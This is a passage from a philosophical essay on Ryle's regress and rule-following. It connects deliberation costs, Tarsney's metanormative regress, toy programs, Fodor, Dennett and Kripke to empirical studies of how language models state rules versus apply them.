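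He also uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Various measures suggest they know they might be wrong. But checking every quick answer would take too much effort, and anyone who doesn't check them all will sometimes let a wrong one through. So people may be managing their thinking rationally even when they give an irrational answer. Nadia faces a similar problem. If she spends a second on each of eighteen moves, she has time to spend ten seconds on each of the other two. Even if she chooses those two as well as anyone could, she may miss a third position where she needed to think.

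Thorstad's example of a mother who takes out too large a loan is less convincing. She is so occupied with urgent bills that she can't give much thought to long-term debt, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks that she divided her attention rationally but that taking the loan must have been irrational, because her family can blame her for it. But if she couldn't have divided her attention better, it is hard to see why they should blame her.

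Thorstad's standard for actions has a more serious problem. He holds that an action is rational only if no alternative has a higher expected value, and that the effort of finding the best action counts only when we assess the deliberation. He also says that rationality can't require people to use methods beyond their abilities. A perfect calculator could find the best move in any chess position, which no human can do. If the expected value of a move is what such a calculator would assign to it, then grandmasters often move irrationally, simply because they aren't perfect calculators. If it depends on what Nadia can tell in a second, her first idea may have had the highest expected value. In that case her blunder was rational, and the assessments of her habit and her move no longer differ. Thorstad allows that an action can be highly rational without being the best, which makes the verdict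 on grandmasters less harsh, but he would still have to say whose expectations count.

### A norm that binds people who doubt it

Thorstad assesses both actions and ways of deliberating by their expected value. People who doubt that this is the right standard may wonder whether they have to meet it. Tarsney discusses such doubt in ethics. Suppose a diner is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is harmless and slightly better for her (worth 1), and 40 per cent sure that it is a serious wrong (worth −10). Ordering something else is worth 0. If she acts on the moral theory she finds more probable, she eats the meat. If she goes by the average value of eating meat, weighted by probability, she gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4 and orders something else. Moral theories are first-order norms, and these two ways of dealing with doubt about them are second-order norms. If she is unsure which of the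 two is right, she seems to need a third-order norm.

A regress results from three assumptions, put here more simply than in Tarsney's paper:

1. A person who has some doubt about whether a norm permits an option may not choose it on the strength of that norm, unless a higher norm that applies to her permits it in light of the doubt.
2. A reasonable person has some doubt at every level about whether the norms permit any given option.
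3. A reasonable person may sometimes choose something.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the regress by rejecting assumption 2. Philip Trammell proved that under certain conditions the norms at higher levels come to agree, so the doubt no longer matters. But Tarsney points out that these conditions exclude some popular norms, including the norm that the diner should act on the more probable theory.

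Andrew Sepielli suggested that only conscious doubts matter. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord on one without hesitating, whereas on a banjo he has to try. Nadia likewise feels no doubt when she moves at once. Sepielli concedes that this solves only the psychological problem of how people manage to act, not the problem of how they can do so without being reckless. The appeal to competence has the same limitation.

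Tarsney rejects assumption 1. He argues that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about it, and that any general theory of rationality will apply even to people who reject it. But he resists the conclusion that the true moral theory simply binds everyone, including people with good reasons to think it false. He uses an example from Abelard Podgorski. You are undecided between two moral theories, and can either play safe, which is worth 0 on both, or take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are worth 1 and −2 on one theory, and −2 and 1 on the other. On either theory the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so you should play safe. But suppose you also know that the gamble will turn out whichever way is better according to the true theory, so it is certain to be worth 1. If only the true moral theory matters, you must turn down an option that you know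 to be better.

Tarsney thinks the norm that applies to everyone is the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to do what they believe they have most reason to do. He assumes for the sake of argument that when they are unsure they should go by the average, as in the calculation about the meat. The principle takes account of the diner's doubts about morality but not her doubts about the principle itself, so the regress ends at the second level. Tarsney justifies the principle on the ground that being rational just is responding appropriately to one's beliefs about reasons. He is therefore not making the strong claim, since a norm can apply to people who doubt it and still have a justification.

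Tarsney raises the best objection himself in an earlier draft, *Metanormative Regress* (2019). Suppose the diner has come across excellent arguments against going by the average and is almost certain that it is the wrong way to decide. It seems odd to call her irrational for not doing it, especially on the basis of a principle about acting on one's own beliefs. Tarsney answers that rationality concerns her beliefs about what matters, such as the suffering of animals, and that being rational matters only because it generally helps her do what she has most reason to do. This is consistent, but he admits that it leaves the norms of rationality unable to help anyone who is unsure what those norms are.

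The draft also compares this regress with Carroll's. Tarsney suggests that both may show that some norms aren't premises, but that the two problems are probably different. The Tortoise doesn't doubt that modus ponens is valid. Its refusal shows that a norm must have a role other than that of an accepted premise. It doesn't obviously follow that the norm applies to people who reject it, which is the conclusion of the regress of doubt.

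Tarsney's argument concerns agents for whom thinking takes no time or effort. He argues that its conclusion extends to people, because it would be strange if norms demanded more of agents who are less able to meet them. But an agent who can think without time or effort never has to decide when to stop, and in the draft he sets the deliberation regress aside as a separate problem. He also accepts that when deliberation does take time or effort, there may be grounds to reject the demand that an agent take account of every doubt. Nadia has such grounds, since she has two seconds for each move. These grounds concern the time and effort her thinking takes, so they support deliberating in one way rather than another, but they don't show that the move she made was a good one.

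## Programs: where the regress stops in a machine

Nobody can yet fully inspect how people draw conclusions or stop deliberating. A short computer program can at least imitate both, and a programmer can inspect every step it takes.

### A program for Achilles

Suppose a program stores three lines of text: A, B and C, where C reads "if A and B then Z". It can carry out only one instruction, LIST, which prints every stored line. If Achilles adds the Tortoise's next hypothetical, "if A and B and C then Z", LIST prints four lines. If he adds a thousand more, it prints 1,004. Z appears within every line except A and B, but never on a line of its own.

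A programmer now adds an instruction called DETACH. It finds a line that begins with "if", checks whether every condition in that line also has a line of its own, and if so copies whatever comes after "then" onto a new line. When it runs on A, B and C, it adds Z in one step, and the other 1,001 hypotheticals make no difference. DETACH implements modus ponens. Richter (2020) points out in *Logic, Language, and Calculus* that the matching conditional can't do this, because its conclusion remains part of the conditional.

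DETACH works on any line that begins with "if", so it also goes from the general to the particular, which Harry couldn't do. It does this by comparing strings of characters, which is much like the pattern-matching in Chudnoff's account of cognitive architecture.

The programmer could instead type in a description of DETACH: "For any line 'if X and Y then W', if X and Y are lines too, add the line W." A program that can only list lines will print this one along with the others. To get Z from it, the machine needs an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out.

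| Stored lines | What the program can do | Does Z get a line of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | List | No |
| A, B, C and 1,001 more hypotheticals | List | No |
| A, B, C and the text of DETACH | List | No |
| A, B, C | List and detach | Yes |
| A, B, C and the text of DETACH | List and interpret instructions | Yes |

### From interpreters to circuits

The interpreter is a program too, so the programmer could store it as text and have another interpreter run it. If each interpreter takes ten steps to carry out one step of the program it reads, then in a stack of three, one step of DETACH takes a thousand steps at the bottom. If the stack were endless, DETACH would never start, because each interpreter does something only when the one below runs it.

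Real stacks end in a processor. To check whether A has a line of its own, the machine compares letters, which it stores as patterns of voltages. In the usual code, A is 01000001 and B is 01000010. A processor can compare them by sending the eight pairs of digits through eight gates. Each gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage is high when its two inputs differ. For A and B, the last two gates go high, so the letters are different. The way a gate's transistors are connected makes its output high or low. An engineer's manual may contain a rule for what the gate does, but the gate doesn't contain that rule or look it up.

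In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine by reading that machine's instructions from a tape. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, uses this machine to explain how theorists of the mind hope to stop the regress. The tape holds the data and the instructions of the machine to be imitated. The designer builds the universal machine's own instructions into the part that reads the tape, rather than writing them on the tape. Both sets of instructions are finite. According to Livingston, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*, Turing defended this restriction by pointing out that human memory and the number of possible states of mind are finite.

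### A loop that stops thinking

The deliberation regress stops in the same way. A program can contain a loop that estimates the benefit of another computation, compares it with the time and other resources the computation would use, and then either computes further or acts. The loop runs this test on every round, with no earlier step to decide whether to run it.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) presents an early system that learns such a test. In one experiment, the program must predict something, such as whether a share price will go up or down. It scores 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. Each computation produces one piece of evidence for "up" or "down" and deducts a fixed amount from its score. At every point the program can stop and predict or compute further, up to a limit of 29 computations.

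The simplest test, which Lin, Kolobov and colleagues gave their agents, treats the next computation as the last. This can make a program stop too early. With no evidence either way, a prediction is worth 0 on average. One piece of evidence for "up" raises the probability of "up" to 2/3 in this model, and predicting it is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The next piece will agree with probability 2/3, which makes the prediction worth 1/2, or disagree with probability 1/3, which brings the program back to an even chance and a value of 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, so a second computation gains nothing, and the program stops after one, however small the penalty for another. But if the evidence were tied, a third piece would break the tie and make a prediction worth 1/5. Once the calculation includes this possibility, going on is worthwhile whenever the penalty for each computation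 is less than 0.05.

Callaway and colleagues' test combines the one-step estimate with an estimate of the value of perfect information. They searched for the best combination over 500 rounds of training, with 2,500 trial predictions in each. The resulting program scored at most 5.19 per cent below the best possible policy. Where more than one computation was worth making, it beat the one-step test by 6.78 to 35.8 per cent.

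In a separate simulation of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, the researchers also counted the overhead of running the test and found that the method was still worth using. But they did this accounting themselves, and the program doesn't work out whether its test is worth running. If it did, it would run that further calculation without first deciding whether to.

### Little men who need no instructions

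The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human minds could stop Ryle's regress in much the same way as computers do. In a 1968 paper, he explains shoe-tying by imagining a little man in the head who looks up the instructions in a pamphlet. The instructions end in elementary operations, which the nervous system performs without further instructions. Fodor denies that imagining the little man is a way to avoid explaining how people tie their shoes. In an extract reprinted by Pasanek (2011), he says that the little man only stands in temporarily for whatever faculties apply the information, and that he knows of no correct theory of those faculties. Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent isn't conscious of using.

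Fodor returned to the problem in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, which Tanney discusses at length. He held that people understand an English word by representing, in an inner language, what the word applies to. But understanding the inner language would seem to require another language, and so on. Fodor answered that a computer doesn't have to translate its machine language into anything else. Expressions in that language correspond directly to physical states and operations, and engineers build the machine so that these follow one another in the right order.

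In *Competition in the brain*, Daniel Dennett (2008) quotes his 1978 description of how a programmer divides a clever task among a committee of inner agents, each less clever than the whole, and then divides up their tasks too. Eventually each agent needs only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace it. DETACH divides up in the same way, with one part that finds the lines beginning with "if", another that looks for the conditions, and another that copies the conclusion. Looking for a condition comes down to comparing letters, which comes down to comparing digits, and a gate can do that.

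By 2008 Dennett thought he had stopped the series "at least one step too early". He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and influence, whereas the parts of a computer get their power whether or not they do anything useful. He still held that the series is finite and that a machine could replace a neuron.

Ryle compared intelligence to money that everyone borrows and nobody owns. Fodor and Dennett can reply that an intelligent performance doesn't have to get its intelligence from an intelligent part. The parts may produce it together, just as DETACH produces Z although no single gate does. This is a good answer to the objection that a mind with inner instructions would need an endless series of inner readers. Giving it means rejecting the premise that considering a truth can make an act intelligent only if the considering is intelligent too.

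It is less clear that this explains what makes a performance good. In another extract from the 1968 paper that Pasanek reprints, Fodor says that the little man has a pamphlet called "Speaking Latin" but none called "Speaking Latin Fluently". If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, doing that well would need still more, and a version of Ryle's regress would follow. Fodor is surely right, but if the good speaker and the bad one use the same pamphlet, the difference between them lies in how the little man carries out the instructions, and Fodor had said he had no theory of that.

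### What Ryle was arguing about

Tanney thinks Fodor's reply misses the point of the regress, which is that acting rationally can't *require* prior deliberation. Even if a mechanism can stand in for deliberation without causing a regress, it doesn't follow that rational action requires either.

In Fodor's model of choice, the agent lists the options, predicts what would probably follow from each, ranks the results and chooses accordingly. He concedes that angels might be rational by reflex, without these steps, and that someone could go through every step and still act irrationally because her beliefs were superstitious or her preferences perverse. But he maintains that something like the model may be "empirically necessary" for human beings. Tanney asks what reason there is to believe this. She argues that the model was plausible because people sometimes deliberate that way, and that a built-in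 mechanism has very little in common with such deliberation. She finds the same gap in his theory of language. Fodor says that people need an inner language to learn English, but that the question of how they learn the inner language doesn't arise, because it is innate. This doesn't explain why people couldn't learn English by training and practice, with an innate capacity to catch on.

These objections show that Fodor can't derive his mechanisms from the concept of rational action. He could still defend them as a hypothesis about the brain, to be judged by how well it predicts what people do. Tanney would answer that the brain may be the wrong place to look. A Martian who wanted to know why a penny buys things wouldn't find out by examining the penny in a laboratory, because its purchasing power depends on banks and markets. She and Fodor disagree about whether rationality is like purchasing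 power in this respect, and the regress doesn't settle the question.

Tanney also argues that a rule changes its role when an engineer builds it into a machine. As a child, she put a cup of milk into oatmeal biscuits when the recipe called for a tablespoon. The recipe can show what went wrong because a cook is able to depart from it. Ryle called such rules performance rules and contrasted them with laws of nature, which nothing can break. A person following a performance rule has to consult it and apply it, and can go wrong in doing either. Tanney thinks a machine can't make these mistakes, because it has to act as the rule requires unless it breaks down. If its physical states are rules only because somebody interprets them that way, the theory needs an inner interpreter again. If they work without interpretation, calling them rules explains nothing more. She concludes that any rule-following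 is done by the designer. Even when engineers train a network instead of writing its rules, the trainer decides which outputs count as right.

The toy program gives her only part of what she wants. In the version with an interpreter, the text of DETACH affects what the program does. If someone changes "add the line W" to "add the line X", the program adds a second A and never gets to Z. Fodor had drawn the same distinction using planets, which conform to Kepler's laws even though no representation of those laws is among the causes of their motion.

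The program can also go wrong while all its hardware works. Suppose the programmer carelessly writes a version of DETACH that checks only the first condition of each line. Given A and C without B, it adds Z. Every gate has done what its wiring makes it do, so errors don't disappear from machines as completely as Tanney suggests. But Tanney seems to be right that we can call this an error only by comparing the program with modus ponens or with what the programmer meant it to do, neither of which appears in a description of the circuit.

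### Which program a machine is running

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machines are among the ten kinds of fact that Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects as answers to his question about plus and quus. If the sceptic is right, a machine does not settle which rule it embodies.

A machine that stores each number as eight binary digits can hold nothing larger than 255. If it is given 200 + 100, it outputs 44, because 300 needs a ninth digit and the machine drops it. The machine may be adding and have run out of room, or it may be correctly performing a different operation, which subtracts 256 from any sum above 255. Both descriptions fit everything the machine does. A ninth digit would only move the problem to larger numbers. Turing's abstract machines avoid it because their tape never runs out, and a finite table of instructions for adding determines the answer to every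 sum. But this helps with a physical machine only if something makes it true that the machine implements that table rather than another.

Breakdowns cause a further difficulty. If a wire melts in a machine running the correct version of DETACH, and the machine then treats every condition after the first as satisfied, it will behave exactly like an undamaged machine running the careless version. Kripke argues that we can say a machine has malfunctioned only if we already take it to be computing a particular function.

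Whether a circuit is broken depends on what it is for. An engineer could look inside and find the melted wire, but if somebody had left that connection out on purpose, the same circuit would be working correctly. With most machines we can ask the designer or read the specification, so Kripke's argument gives no reason to doubt that ordinary computers run the programs we think they run. It does challenge the claim that Jones means plus because she is a kind of adding machine. Jones has no specification, and if we look for one in what her teachers intended, the sceptic will ask what *they* meant by "+".

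### Code as written know-how

In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) claims that executable code is knowing how in Ryle's sense, "written down in a form that runs". He uses "knowledge" as Karl Popper did, for something that books and libraries can contain even if nobody knows it. On this view, a constant in a program is a piece of knowing that, and an algorithm is a piece of knowing how.

This fits the toy program in one way. Monperrus points out that data does nothing except through the code that reads it, and A, B and C do nothing until DETACH runs. But the text of DETACH also did nothing when the program could only list it, and the same text later produced Z. If an interpreter took "add" to mean "delete", the text would never produce Z. So the example shows at most that a text together with a machine that runs it can do what a person with the know-how does. Monperrus could accept this,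 since he says that code needs a machine to execute it. But it makes code more like a recipe, which also does nothing until somebody cooks.

Ryle also required a readiness to notice and correct lapses, which a good clock lacks. Monperrus is relevant here because programmers also write tests, which run other code and compare the result with an expected one. One test for DETACH might check that it adds Z when A, B and C are present, and another that it doesn't add Z when B is missing. The careless version passes the first test and fails the second, so a program that comes with both tests can detect a lapse.

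The tests get their standard from somewhere else, though. In Monperrus's example of a program that calculates radiation doses, a test takes a new reading from a detector and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2 per cent or more. The standard there comes from a measurement. No detector can measure whether Z follows from A and C alone, so whoever writes the test for DETACH has to know already. And if code counted as know-how only once a test had checked it, the tests would need tests, because they are code too. Monperrus doesn't require this. He says that only the parts somebody has tested are verified, and in his own study of AI coding agents, which write and run programs, 33 of 41 software projects written entirely by one developer's agents had no tests at all.

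The careless version of DETACH ends in the same gates as the correct one, and a loop that always stops after one computation ends its deliberation just as surely as the loop Callaway and colleagues trained. Running a program proves that a chain of instructions can end in something that isn't an instruction. It doesn't prove that the chain ends in a competence, because that also depends on what the program should have produced, which a run doesn't show.

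## What trained models show about stating a rule and applying it

A programmer wrote DETACH, but the rules by which a language model gets from one piece of text to the next come from training on examples. A user can also type a rule into the model in plain English, and the model can often state rules itself, so researchers can compare what it states with what it does.

### From the prompt to the next token

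A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes the main operation, attention. Each layer scores the tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes each token's information into the current one in proportion to its share. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

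All of these results depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Training first adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token of existing texts, and later to make it produce answers that people prefer or that are correct. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Suppose a prompt contains a statement of modus ponens, followed by "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained". All three sentences enter the computation as tokens, and the weights have to produce "the streets are wet" from them. The interpreter played the same role for the text of DETACH. A longer statement of the rule gives the same weights more tokens to process, which may help because weights can respond better to one wording than to another. But the weights must already respond suitably to the statement, which Harry couldn't do with universal instantiation.

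Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which breaks a hard problem into smaller steps that can each use earlier results. The same computation produces every token of this reasoning. The first token has no written reasoning before it, and a model that had to write reasoning before every token could never start. So the weak claim, that some acts don't follow a guiding act of the same kind, is true of these models because of how they work. Experiments are needed to find out whether they take their unguided steps well.

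### How a model adds, and how it explains adding

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) traces how the AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum as "near 92", while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get "ends in 5", and combining these results gives 95.

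The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced how the model produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to add by a different process.

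This is good evidence that the model didn't apply the method it stated. But the explanation came after the answer, so it doesn't show that a stated method can never guide a model. If the model had written out the school method first, each digit it wrote could have affected the next.

The study also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Counting 36 volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. So the model uses the same mechanism for last digits in very different settings, and changing the mechanism changes the answer as expected. This is evidence that the model has at least part of a competence, and not only that its outputs are correct. But the model could still be computing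 a quus that differs from plus only for much longer numbers.

A model may also do better at a task than at questions about it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models' implicit linguistic ability with what they state when asked, and calls the difference the inarticulate gap. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the average gap for the languages with the most training text falls from 0.228 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the largest. Part of the gap may come from the format of the questions, because models not trained to answer questions show it too. But larger models' answers seem to match their implicit ability more closely, at least for these languages.

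### Defining a concept without being able to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. When it only had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, it was wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

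In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Here the model could judge a rhyme but not produce one, although on Ryle's view both take the same skill.

Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that the models don't understand the concepts. They assume that a person who can define a concept correctly can also use it. Ryle's stupid chess player, who memorises every maxim and still plays badly, is a counterexample. The results support separating the ability to state a rule from the ability to apply it, but they don't show that the two separate only in machines. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, reasons in writing before it answers, and it did about as badly as the rest.

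### The right strategy and the wrong button

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to carry it out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of this gap. In it, Gemma2 27B plays a game with several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Always pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is a poor strategy, because an untried one may be better.

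A standard algorithm called UCB solves this problem by adding a bonus to each button's average reward, with a larger bonus for buttons pressed less often. It tries every button once before comparing these scores. In one common version, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. If red has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and blue 0.4 over two, red scores 0.5 + 0.70 = 1.20 and blue scores 0.4 + 1.58 = 1.98, so the algorithm presses blue.

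The researchers had Gemma2 27B write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time and the best button it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). The calculation was already in the text when the model chose, so this is stronger evidence than the arithmetic example that a correct statement needn't guide what follows it.

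The failure may be fairly narrow, though. By Schmied and colleagues' definitions, the first kind of choice differs from the right one only when the model hasn't tried the right button. When they made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. So it may have been able to act on calculations in general, but it seems to have had a strong habit of going back to buttons that had already given it rewards. Vera similarly knew the maxim about rooks but lacked the disposition to think of it when she needed it.

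Training by reward weakened the habit. In the smallest version of Gemma2, it raised the share of buttons the model tried by 12 percentage points. The training changed the weights according to how well the model's own attempts turned out, as Devitt and Roberts imagine a coach doing with Harry. The model received no new statement of the strategy.

By contrast, a smaller model given the same kind of test had trouble mainly with the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B calculated correctly at 13.7 per cent of steps and, when it did, acted on the result 41.6 per cent of the time. A version with further training calculated correctly at 16.5 per cent of steps and acted on the result 50.3 per cent of the time. Pressing one of the three buttons at random would be right a third of the time, so the first model's correct calculations seem to have had little influence on its choices.

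Some other results seem to show the same gap but are weaker evidence for it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models see a record of which options paid off, along with reports from a source that may be lying. Qwen models that correctly answered that the source reports the opposite of every result still followed its reports about new options more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama did better, but acted on its own answer in fewer than half the cases. The question about the source and the choice between options were in separate prompts, so the model couldn't see its earlier answer when it chose. The result therefore shows that a model can answer a question correctly and fail to use the answer elsewhere, but not that it would ignore the answer if it were in the prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a starker conflict, in which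 gpt-oss-20b reports that a direction in a maze-like grid is blocked and moves that way regardless, but it gives only three such cases as illustrations.

### Whether newer models have the gap

Newer models can still state a rule but fail to apply it on some tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) cites Ryle's distinction and tests GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on an economics problem in which two firms choose locations along a line and then set prices. On three questions that required working backwards from market data, GPT-4.1-mini got from the right principle to a correct execution in one answer out of 135. Singh also told the models to state the principles first, then make predictions, then decide. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 0.31 points out of 10 and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40.

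So stating a principle first doesn't reliably help, even when the principle is right. The study has only eight questions, and another model marked the answers, although a human marker gave the same score to 176 of the 180 answers that both marked. One result also suggests that models with more built-in reasoning don't always have a smaller gap. On a question about classifying transport costs, GPT-5-mini scored 4.22 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.61, because GPT-5-mini often made the right diagnosis and then gave the wrong classification.

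*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the gap is the largest source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. It also argues that the gap covers several kinds of failure, which vary with the system and the situation. A model may fail to combine facts it has read correctly, respond to irrelevant cues, or choose the wrong next goal. In a simulated household, a fast model that doesn't reason in writing read its situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next goal improved its results by 16 points, and no amount of extra facts had the same effect.

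That last result concerns relevance, not the step from a rule to its application. It gives some support to Weatherson's view that picking out what matters takes a separate skill. But a goal is also information, and giving the model a goal does some of the choosing for it.

When a model can write an algorithm but can't carry it out, *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests handing the algorithm to an ordinary interpreter, as some commercial chatbots already do. In these cases the model stated the procedure well enough but lacked a way to run it.

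### Carrying out a plan over many steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that didn't require them to find a strategy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

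A small rate of error is enough to produce such failures. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*ᵗ. This falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Steps before the chance of a perfect run falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

So a model can fail a long task even though it can apply the rule well at each step. But the models' error rate rose as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with no errors in the record, models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start. The more errors the researchers put into the record, the worse the models did, and this was true of larger models too.

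By Ryle's standard, these models had a habit of adding correctly rather than a skill. Ryle's skilled person is ready to notice and correct her lapses, but the models were more likely to make new mistakes when they saw mistakes in the record. A plausible reason is that they have learned to continue text in the way it has been going, and the most natural continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

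Models that reasoned in writing weren't affected by their earlier mistakes, and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of these models were given the same kind of plan, so the improvement didn't come from a better statement of it. Writing down each subtotal reduces the task to additions that the model can do reliably without further reasoning. This fits the usual answer to the regress well, because written reasoning works only if the model is good at the steps it does without reasoning. However, a model that is unaffected by its earlier mistakes doesn't necessarily correct them, so it meets only part of what Ryle required.

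### Longer numbers than in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turn Kripke's problem about plus and quus into a test of what a model does with numbers larger than those in its training, which is finite, like Jones's past sums. They trained several small models on additions up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of sums with every digit correct.

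| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with the column of each digit marked | 20 digits | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

High scores within the training range don't show that a model will follow the rule for addition outside it. The low scores are harder to interpret. A model may have learned something other than addition, or it may have learned to add columns but lose track of which digits belong in the same column. The last row suggests that losing track of columns is part of the explanation, because marking the columns gives a model no information about carrying. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't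 fully separate reading long numbers from adding them.

They also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive and gave it a rule to follow. It was to assume that they were, go through the list from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Stating a rule can therefore improve a model's answers without making it apply the rule reliably.

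In a further experiment, models received a complete procedure for addition. At each step, they had to add the last digits and the carry, write the new digit in front of their earlier result, and remove the last digits. They had to record every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90 to 39 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82 per cent to zero.

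Barman and colleagues take such declines as signs that the models haven't mastered the rule. But occasional slips would produce a decline almost as steep as Qwen3-32B's. If it slipped at a constant rate per digit and got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, it would get 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B should still get 25 per cent right, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

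The recorded steps are more revealing than the totals. Given 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen3-32B removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the result of every column. Its final step would have given 100,000. It then gave the answer as 96,460, which is correct. Across 1,000 problems it gave 594 correct sums, and only 28 of them matched what its own record led to. Its carries were right 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. (The paper's main text attributes 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums to a correct execution of the procedure, but its appendix seems to find none.)

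These answers conform to the rule for addition, but the model didn't reach them by following the procedure in the prompt. Stating the procedure still helped with 35-digit numbers, where Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent right, against 26 per cent when it answered directly and 14 per cent when it worked step by step in its own way. It's unclear why the prompt helped, but the model doesn't seem to have adopted a rule in Birman's sense.

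In another experiment, the models had to find a formula in a word problem and apply it to a new one. For example, a farmer who collects *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest at *d* dollars each earns (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the right formula in 191 cases and solved the new problem in 181 of them. With numbers of up to 13 digits, this fell to 90 out of 191. But it did about as badly overall when it had to solve the problem with the same large numbers without first writing a formula, so its difficulty was probably with the arithmetic and not with applying a general formula to a case.

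Correct answers can be just as misleading. On 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, with the relevant rule in the prompt, OLMo-2-32B got 57.4 per cent right but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 per cent. Qwen3-32B got 62 per cent right, nearly always with a sound derivation. Judged by their answers alone, the two models would seem about equally good at applying the rules.

All ten models in these experiments are open models of small or moderate size, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' written reasoning mode. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that turning it on would make a large difference. But even perfect sums of 1,000-digit numbers wouldn't rule out every quus-like function. A failure on longer numbers also wouldn't prove that a model lacks the rule, since Jones would fail too if the numbers were long enough.

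### When a model stops thinking

A model that reasons in writing stops reasoning when it produces a token that marks the end. Like any other token, this one has some probability of coming next at every step, so the model doesn't first have to decide whether to stop. It may write that it should check its work once more, but the same computation produces those words. The model therefore avoids the deliberation regress in the same way as the rover that always plans for ten seconds.

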